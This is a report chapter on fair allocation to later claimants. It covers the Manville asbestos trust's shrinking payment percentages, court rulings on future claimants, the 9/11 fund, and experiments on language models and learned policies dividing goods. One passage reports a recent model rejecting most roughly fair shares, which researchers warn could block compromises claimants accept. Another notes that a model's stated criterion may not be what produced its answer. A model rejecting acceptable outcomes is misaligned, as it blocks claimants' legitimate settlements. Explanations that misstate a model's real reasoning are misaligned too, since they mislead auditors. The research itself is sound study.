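| When the person claimed | Value of the claim | Percentage paid | Payment |
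|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before the 1990 halt | $200,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| Settled before November 1990 but still unpaid | $200,000 | About 70 | About $140,000 |
| Paid under the 1995 settlement | $200,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Filed after October 2000, under the 1995 values | $200,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Paid at 5 percent under the 2002 values | $350,000 | 5 | $17,500 |
| Paid at 7.5 percent under the 2002 values | $350,000 | 7.5 | $26,250 |

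A person who claimed in 1989 could receive 20 times as much as someone with the same illness who claimed in 2001. Inflation makes the later payments worth even less, since $26,250 in 2010 was worth about $15,000 in 1989 prices.

The early payments also used up a large part of the fund. By September 1994 the trust had paid $1.07 billion to about 29,000 claimants. Austern (2002) told a Senate committee that by August 2002 it had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000. The first 6 percent of these claimants had received about 37 percent of the money paid by then. They received an average of $37,000 each, and later claimants about $3,900, although some of that gap may reflect milder injuries in the later group.

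The increase in 2002 shows that a trust can partly protect one group of later claimants at the expense of another. People with mesothelioma recovered most of what they had lost in the cut to 5 percent. For most people with other diseases, the trust tightened its medical requirements, lowered its valuations or did both.

### Why the forecasts failed

Lederer compared the claims that had arrived by 2005 with three of the trust's forecasts.

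| Forecast made in | Cancer claims received | Other claims received |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 77% more than forecast | 163% more than forecast |
| 1997 | 40% more than forecast | 12% more than forecast |
| 2001 | 8% fewer than forecast | 22% fewer than forecast |

The forecasts improved, though the 2001 one had been running for only about five years. Cancer claims are easier to predict because the number of cancers depends on how much asbestos people breathed in. Many of the other claims came from people whose scarring barely affected them. The number of these claims depends on whether law firms organise mass x-ray screenings and on how easily the trust pays.

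The trust's own rules therefore changed the number of claims it was trying to forecast. Claims for diseases other than cancer rose steeply after the 1995 settlement made claiming simpler. Growth slowed when the trust began checking x-rays, and claims surged again after a legal settlement ended the dispute over those checks. People rushed to file before stricter requirements took full effect in October 2003, and claims fell sharply afterwards. RIPE NCC had a similar problem when companies opened extra accounts to collect more internet addresses.

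The trust did have a warning from Alexander Walker. In 1983 he published a central estimate of 45,000 claims between 1982 and 2009, but cautioned that the total could exceed 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on their x-rays filed claims. By 2005, about 573,000 people with diseases other than cancer had filed claims. Lederer concludes that seemingly extreme outcomes deserve more weight than forecasters gave them.

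Giving a range instead of a single number didn't solve the problem. A court-appointed panel of experts estimated that 176,000 to 619,000 people would file claims from 1993 to 2049, and preferred a figure of 314,000. The trust had received about 201,000 claims by the end of 1992 and, according to RAND, 817,264 by September 2009, so about 616,000 arrived in less than 17 years. That nearly equals the panel's highest estimate for the full 57 years.

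These errors don't tend to cancel out, unlike those in Sinclair and colleagues' food pantry model. A new wave of screening or a looser medical standard can raise the number of claims for years.

The number of future claims was still very uncertain after 17 years of experience. In 2005 the trust had about $1.7 billion left, and its forecasters expected between 600,000 and 1.5 million more claims. That was enough for an average payment of between $1,100 and $2,800, before investment earnings and running costs.

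### Separate representation for the ill and the exposed

The original Manville plan took future claimants into account. The bankruptcy court had appointed a legal representative for them, and more than 90 percent of the injured people who could already claim approved the plan. Neither helped, because the plan relied on a forecast that was far too low and paid people in full until the money ran out.

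The courts then had to decide who could agree to a smaller share on behalf of people who weren't yet ill. In 1992 an appeals court rejected the first attempt to restructure the trust, because groups that the settlement treated differently had no separate representatives. The court at first thought that people near the front of the queue also needed their own representative, but it changed its mind in 1993 after evidence that a place in the queue was never meant to give anyone a right to payment.

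The Supreme Court took up the same question in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Twenty asbestos companies had agreed to a settlement that would bind nearly everyone exposed to their products who had not yet sued, whether or not they were ill. It set payments for each disease without adjusting them for inflation. A few named people, some ill and some only exposed, represented everyone as a single group.

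The Court held that this was inadequate because the interests of current and future claimants conflicted. People who are already ill want large payments now, while people who have only been exposed want a fund that will still be large enough, after inflation, if they fall ill in 20 years. A single negotiator can get more for the first group by accepting less for the second. Many exposed people might also not know they had been exposed, so they couldn't make an informed choice about whether to leave the settlement.

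*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion that claimants could not opt out of. Its supporters argued that everyone had to share the money because it was limited. The Court found that they had not proved the limit, since the total came largely from their own agreement. It also held that present and future claimants needed separate groups with their own lawyers. Some of the lawyers who negotiated for everyone also had present clients whose settlements depended partly on the wider deal.

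Congress had meanwhile turned the Manville arrangement into a general law. Section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code, passed in 1994, lets a company transfer its asbestos liabilities to a trust and protects the company from later lawsuits over them. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and the trust must give reasonable assurance that it can value and pay similar present and future claims "in substantially the same manner".

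The protection has gaps. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan, but RAND points out that neither future claimants nor their representative can vote. A company can also negotiate most of the plan before it files for bankruptcy, when the court doesn't yet have to appoint the representative.

Before its bankruptcy, the boiler maker Combustion Engineering paid many present claimants most of what they were owed but left each of them a small unpaid remainder, which entitled them to vote on the bankruptcy plan. They could therefore approve a plan whose costs would fall mainly on other people. An appeals court overturned the plan's approval in 2004, partly because it doubted that the plan treated later claimants fairly.

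### Setting and revising the percentage

Asbestos trusts now try to pay every claimant the same percentage of their claim's value. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how trustees set this percentage. They compare the trust's assets and expected earnings with the expected value of present and future claims. They review the percentage periodically, and generally need the consent of both the future claimants' representative and a committee representing present claimants to change it.

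An error in predicting the number of claims can leave people with very different amounts. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and expects 100,000 claims worth $100,000 each. It can afford to pay 10 percent of each claim, or $10,000 per person, ignoring investment earnings and costs. After paying 50,000 people, it learns that 150,000 more will come, not the 50,000 it expected. It has $500 million left, so each of them can get only $3,333. If the trust had known the true number from the start, it could have paid everyone $5,000.

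An overestimate of claims is easier to correct. If the trust expects 200,000 claims and pays $5,000 on each, but only 100,000 come, it can send everyone another $5,000. Many trusts make such additional payments when they raise their percentage, but the Manville settlement did not require anyone to return money when the percentage fell. Scarcella and Kelso, consultants who have worked for asbestos defendants and insurers, conclude that claimants risk nothing by filing early and may lose by waiting.

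This is a strong argument for starting with low payments, since a trust can find people again and pay them more. But low initial payments hurt sick people who need the money now, some of whom will die before any additional payment arrives. The Manville trust started below its own estimate, but not far enough below.

The trust was also slow to react. Its forecast of future claims rose from about 302,000 in 1993 to 550,000 in 1997, yet it kept paying 10 percent until the cut in 2001. Good investment returns may have made that look affordable, but the trust couldn't recover the extra money it had paid out.

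Other trusts have had similar trouble. Scarcella and Kelso list 27 that had changed their percentage, and most were paying a lower one at the end of 2012 than four years earlier. The average across all trusts, weighted by how much each paid out, had fallen by 30 percent since 2008. A person with mesothelioma would have received about $108,000 from one Owens Corning fund at the end of 2008 and about $24,000 at the end of 2012. A few trusts raised their percentage, including one of the J.T. Thorpe trusts, which went from 38 to 57.

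The Celotex trust has both raised and lowered its payment percentage. It cut the percentage from 9.4 to 6.5 in July 2013 (Celotex Trust, 2014), and its *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) announced an increase to 7.7. By 2023 the percentage had reached 8, and the trust reduced it to 7 (Celotex Trust, 2023). In its rules, the trust acknowledges "inherent uncertainty" about both its assets and its liabilities (Celotex Trust, 2021). It pays individually reviewed claims at the percentage that applies on the day of payment, so a delay of a few months can change the amount a person receives.

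These figures are better evidence about equality than the trusts' own audits, which mainly check for false or unsupported claims. Nearly all the trusts whose rules GAO examined provided for such audits. GAO also found that no court or government official has a legal duty to oversee a trust's administration once the court has approved the plan. RAND's overview did not evaluate how well the trusts performed.

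The consent rule may itself favour present claimants. Their committee has a reason to resist a cut, and every month of delay lets more of them collect the higher percentage. The future claimants' representative can block an increase but can't impose a cut alone. Lowering the percentage automatically when claims exceed the forecast by a set amount would remove that advantage.

### When the government adds money

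The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had a similar shortage but a different outcome. It pays people who became ill after exposure to dust and smoke from the 2001 attacks, including rescue workers and local residents. Congress reopened it in 2011 and by 2015 had set its total budget at about $7.4 billion.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had decided compensation for 225 people with injuries by the end of 2013 and for 20,332 by the end of 2018 (VCF, 2025). In February 2019 its administrator announced that the remaining money would not cover the claims she expected. More people were filing, and more claims involved serious illness or death. People who had already filed but were still waiting would get 50 percent of what the fund would previously have paid, and those who filed after 1 February would get 30 percent.

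For an injury the fund had valued at $200,000, the payment would have fallen to $100,000 for someone in the first group and $60,000 for someone in the second. These cuts were much smaller than those at the Manville trust, but they again fell entirely on people who had not yet been paid, and most heavily on those who filed last.

Survivors and rescue workers campaigned against the cuts, and in July 2019 Congress passed a law that removed the limit. The law provided whatever money the fund would need, let people file until 2090, and restored the full amount to those whose payments had been reduced. VCF (2026) reports that the fund had awarded $16.88 billion by the end of 2025 and received 10,461 claims that year. The old budget would have covered only about 44 percent of those awards, leaving nothing for anyone who fell ill later.

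The law solved the problem by moving the risk of a bad forecast from the claimants to taxpayers. This was possible because the fund lacked only money, and the claimants had public sympathy and could lobby Congress. An asbestos trust can't demand more money from a company that is now legally protected, and a legislature can't refill a dry aquifer.

Injury funds also face an easier counting problem than some other allocators. Nearly all their future claimants were alive when the harm occurred, and the number of people exposed sets an upper limit on how many can fall ill. The funds' decisions affect how many people file but have little effect on who is born. Their experience is therefore most relevant to people who exist but cannot yet be identified, and much less relevant to people like Bea, whose existence depends on the allocation itself.

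Forecasting is harder for an asbestos trust than for a food pantry in one respect, because the trust may need decades to find out whether its forecast was wrong, while a pantry finds out within days and can adjust before the next delivery. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents injured people, reports that the Manville trust is still settling more than 10,000 claims a year.

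## What AI allocators have been shown to do

Human trustees ran the asbestos funds, and they were slow to cut payments when claims exceeded the forecast. Software could recalculate payments every day, but it would protect later claimants only if it reliably applied a rule that took them into account. The evidence on whether AI can do this comes from language models, policies trained on simulated examples, and prediction scores, which are fixed formulas that rank people by expected benefit.

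### Language models asked to divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten small problems that an earlier study had given to people. They asked the models for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money. The items can be divided so that the first person values theirs at 45, the second at 40 and the third at 45. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone's total 45, but the third person envies the first, whose item they value at 50. Giving the money to the third person ends the envy but leaves totals of 45, 40 and 50. About 55 percent of people chose the equal totals. GPT-4o chose them in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and the other two models never did. About 13 percent of people chose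 the envy-free division. Gemini chose it in 4 percent of its answers, and the other three models never did.

Across all ten problems, 51 percent of Claude's answers were envy-free, compared with 44 percent of people's. The other models gave envy-free answers less often than people did. The models differed most from people on equality. People's most common type of answer, at 12 percent, was a perfectly equal division with no other merit. GPT-4o's most common type, at 20 percent, was efficient but not fair by any of the study's measures, and Llama's, at 31 percent, had the highest total value.

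When the models could choose from a list of four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. Changing the order of the people or goods in the prompt also affected the answers. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most. That may be why GPT-4o and Claude often chose an equal division from a list but rarely produced one themselves.

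Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, compared three models on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems with the rule that maximises Nash welfare, which always achieves envy-freeness up to one good. They scored each division by taking the most envious person and dividing the value of that person's bundle by the value of the other person's bundle without its best item.

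| Allocator | Average fairness score | Total value, as a share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The prompt asked only for a fair division, but the models came close to maximising the total stated value, which favours whoever states the largest values. The researchers told the models not to write out their reasoning, which may have lowered the fairness scores. The models did better on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users.

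The wording of the prompt also affected fairness. When Cookson and colleagues explained envy-freeness up to one good and asked for it by name, allocations became fairer, but fairness still declined as people's total values diverged. When they presented the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini met it much more consistently, while Claude still favoured a high total.

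Much stronger models have since replaced all of these and may not make the same arithmetic errors. But greater ability doesn't seem to bring models closer to people's judgements. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra, on questions that 150 people had already answered. Each question described ten items divided among four people and asked one of them whether their share was acceptable or they wanted to swap. Each model answered about 1,500 questions. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4.

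The newer models were stricter than people. Of a set of shares that were at least roughly fair, people accepted 80 percent when they saw only their own share and 86 percent when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. Han and colleagues warn that a stricter rule isn't safer. Exact fairness is often impossible, so a model that rejects every approximation could block compromises that claimants would accept.

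Two kidney studies differed on how readily models leave the choice to chance. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) presented a choice between giving a kidney to a patient who had never engaged in harmful behaviour, giving it to one who had, and picking either at random. Reasoning models chose the first patient only 9 percent of the time, far less often than people did. Many of their explanations acknowledged the other patient's responsibility for the behaviour but gave priority to equal treatment. An organisation that wants a lottery should therefore run one itself rather than rely on a model to suggest one.

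### Repeated decisions and long lists

Testing whether a model can keep track of what people have already received requires more than one division. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and each task represented a chance to work. The researchers scored each model by multiplying how equally it shared out the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the return on the work.

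The best of the 20 models scored 30.1, while a one-line rule that always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. Assigning tasks at random beat 15 of the models. The models' equality scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the one-line rule. The researchers kept only the last three turns of history in each model's input, which may have made it harder to track how many tasks each recipient had received.

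Shi and colleagues found that instructions could change a model's equality score even when they had no direct bearing on fairness. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality raised its score by 0.23.

The one-line rule won in a group whose membership never changed, but with newcomers it would have the same problem as any rule that equalises running totals.

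Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used records of people seeking housing help in St. Louis. For about 40 percent of all pairs of households, they asked two small models which household was more vulnerable. They combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the process. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. Agreement between rankings based on the city's official scores was above 0.98, even when the researchers broke ties at random.

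The models' disagreement comes partly from changes of judgement and partly from sampling, because a ranking built from a sample of pairs depends on which pairs are in it. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), shows that rankings become more stable as the number of comparisons per household increases, even if the individual judgements are no better. It also counts contradictions within a run, such as putting household A before B, B before C and C before A. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest contradictions, but Qwen's rankings varied least between runs. A household's place could therefore depend on how the software resolved a contradiction or which comparisons it happened to make.

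These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the researchers couldn't send confidential records to an outside company. In a separate test with public data, larger models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair ten times.

### Whether any test included later claimants

None of these experiments with language models included a claimant who arrived after the allocation began, or one who had not yet been born. They show how models treat people described in the prompt, but not whether a model would save anything for people the prompt leaves out.

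Two simulations have changing populations, but in both, the models are members of the group and no allocator distributes resources among them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), models decide how much to donate to one another over 12 rounds. The half with the most resources survive, and new models that can see the survivors' strategies replace the rest. This repeats for ten generations, and newcomers have no claim on a common stock of resources.

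In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five models share a fishery, write their own rules and can exile members. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive. One sentence in the instructions affected how readily the models sacrificed others or themselves. The study tests how members of a group that could shrink treat one another under scarcity, but not how they treat newcomers.

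### Teaching a policy to be fair over time

Engineers train a reinforcement learner by letting it make many decisions in a simulation and rewarding the ones that score well. The learner gradually adjusts its policy to raise the total reward, so engineers who want fairness over time have to build it into the reward.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) trains a learner to allocate resources among ten claimants, two of whom always have high needs. The simulation keeps a running total of what each claimant has received and uses a welfare function to combine the ten totals into one score. The main part of the reward after each decision is the change in that score. Over a run, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the learner can't gain by being fair early and unfair later.

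A long history makes learning harder because the number of possible combinations of running totals keeps growing. The paper proposes letting old payoffs fade. If each payoff loses a tenth of its remaining value every round, someone who receives one unit per round will never have a total above 10. The paper's population is fixed, but fading would also help with newcomers. Someone who joined after 1,000 rounds would be at most 10 units behind instead of 1,000, and would have priority for a much shorter time.

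The reward also has to cover the right people. Suppose there are 12 units of food. Two people are present only on Monday, and two others only on Tuesday. Each day's reward is the amount handed out minus the gap between that day's two people's shares.

| Plan | Monday's reward | Tuesday's reward | Total reward | Total if the gap is measured across all four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units each on Monday, nothing on Tuesday | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
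| 3 units each on both days | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The two plans earn the same total reward because the shares are equal within each day. But reinforcement learners usually discount later rewards a little. If Tuesday's reward counts for 0.9 as much, the second plan is worth only 11.4, and the learner will give everything to Monday's pair. The same thing happens in Walsh's procedure, where the first arrivals take the whole cake and the division still passes the fairness test.

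Measuring the gap across all four people fixes the problem, and so does a reward that values each extra unit less than the one before. If each person's welfare is the square root of their share, the first plan is worth 4.9 and the second is worth 6.6 after the discount. But if every training run ends on Monday night, neither fix works unless the designers also give the leftovers a value, because the learner otherwise gets no reward for saving food.

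*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) allows claimants to enter and leave, but it records payoffs for a fixed number of people or groups, so the designer has to decide in advance whose payoffs to record.

*Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) deals with people who arrive one at a time and need several resources, as in Kash and colleagues' university cluster. At each arrival, a small neural network takes in how far the sequence has progressed, what the newcomer needs, what is left and the previous allocation. It then gives out a proportion of the remaining resources, so it can never allocate more than there is. The training goal combines fairness and usefulness in a formula that can be optimized directly, so the network learns from sampled sequences of arrivals without the trial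 and error of reinforcement learning.

The paper reports that the network balances fairness with much better use of the resources. This is evidence that a learned policy can handle arrivals, but it comes from tests, not from a proof like those for Kash and colleagues' rules. The method also assumes that the total number of arrivals is known. Training a network on sequences of 20 to 40 people gives it no examples with 60, whereas the proof for Guarded-Hope, the rule for food pantries, covers any turnout within its stated limits.

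### The UK liver score

Some institutions already use prediction scores to decide who gets scarce goods. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the UK, began offering livers from donors who had suffered brain death to named patients on a national list. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the earlier system, in which a liver first went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and the centre chose the patient. Some groups still come first, including people who will die soon without a transplant. The service ranks most others by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: to gain more years of life from the livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

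The service could have ranked patients by how urgently they needed a liver or by how well they would do after receiving one. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by net benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and the most years of life in simulations that compared it with both approaches.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The formula uses these to predict how much of the next five years the patient would live with this liver and how much without it, and the score is the difference between the two. The table shows two invented patients.

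| Patient | Years lived out of the next five, without and with the liver | Score | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.0 and 4.8 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Aged 65 | 1.5 and 4.3 | 2.8 | 12 |

The older patient goes first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years in total. The score counts only the first five years, and nearly all of the younger patient's gain comes later.

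New arrivals make this worse, because every new patient with a higher score goes ahead of the younger patient, who may already have waited two years. The younger patient's score rises mainly when they become more ill. The defence is that the younger patient can survive the wait and the older patient can't. That is a good reason to make someone wait once, but it is weaker if new arrivals keep overtaking them until they are too ill for a transplant.

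A longer horizon has drawbacks too. Counting lifetime gains would strongly favour the young, and predictions for 30 years ahead would be much less reliable than those for five. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* says that uncertainty about survival has long made outcomes hard to use in policy, and that most countries have relied on simpler measures of urgency.

In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. These results match the service's aims, but averages can improve even if younger patients wait longer. The service also measures survival from the day a patient joins the list, not from the day of the transplant. This is a better test of fairness to those still waiting because it counts people who die before they are offered a liver.

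NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. New estimates can correct poor predictions, but they don't by themselves lengthen the period the score covers. The national scheme was still in force in NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, which took effect in October 2025. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the benefit score as the way to order the main list.

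### People missing from the data

A formula that predicts survival after a transplant can learn only from patients who had one, because doctors never find out how well the patients they turned down would have done with a transplant. Future patients may also have different diseases or better drugs than past ones, which would make predictions based on old records less accurate. Updating the estimates helps with patients who resemble recent ones, but not with people who have no records, such as those not yet born.

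Language models learn from text, which has similar gaps. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. It attributes the pattern in their answers to public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get much more attention than pensions and routine healthcare. If that explanation is right, models may favour groups that people write about often, and the weight they give to people born in 2150 will depend on how often others have argued for them.

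Allocations also affect who applies next. Suppose 100 people from a town and 100 from nearby villages need help every year. An office helps 60 of the townspeople and 20 of the villagers, and half of those it turns away don't come back. The next year, 80 townspeople and 60 villagers apply. Need hasn't changed, but the villagers' share of applications has fallen from 50 to 43 percent. A program that estimates need from applications would underestimate the villagers' need, and its next allocation could drive more of them away.

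*Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) acknowledges that its randomised methods are limited by the assumption that arrivals don't depend on earlier results. It says that feedback loops, such as those in recommendation systems, better fit the model of an adaptive adversary, against which random draws give no protection. Tests on old records have the same weakness, because the people in those records were responding to the old allocation rule.

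### The case for machines

Human allocators also don't always follow their own rules. In Pokharel and colleagues' St. Louis data, the official score was supposed to guide caseworkers. It ranked a household that received intensive help above one that didn't about 69 percent of the time among single adults, 53 percent among families and 51 percent among young people. The last two figures are barely better than chance. Some of the mismatch reflects which homes were free at the time, and caseworkers may have had good reasons to depart from the score, but an applicant could not have predicted the result from the published rule.

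A fixed formula gives two people with the same answers the same score, whichever official is on duty. It can still be unfair, because it can be biased in the same way every time. Han and colleagues add that if many organisations use models with the same strict rule, they may all reject the same claimant. Still, a consistent bias is easier to find and correct than one that varies between officials.

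Speed is another advantage. The transplant service changed its estimates for the whole national list on a single day. It could also suspend part of the scheme, as it did in March 2020 because of the pandemic, when it told liver centres to consider offers for any of their patients and not only the one selected using the score. It restored the normal procedure in July. But software removes only the delay in calculating, and people still had to agree to each change to the liver scheme.

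Formulas are also easier to audit than language models. Anyone with the liver formula can change a patient's age, keep the other 27 facts the same and see how the score changes. A language model's answer may depend on the order of the names or on how long its explanation is allowed to be. Han and colleagues recommend asking a model for its criterion, although the criterion it gives may not be the one that produced the answer.

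Cookson and colleagues suggest having a language model interpret people's circumstances and a conventional algorithm decide the shares. The model could, for example, spot that two goods are substitutes or that somebody has probably made a mistake in stating a value. The algorithm could also set aside a reserve for people who haven't arrived yet, so their protection wouldn't depend on whether the prompt mentioned them, and an auditor could check the size of the reserve.
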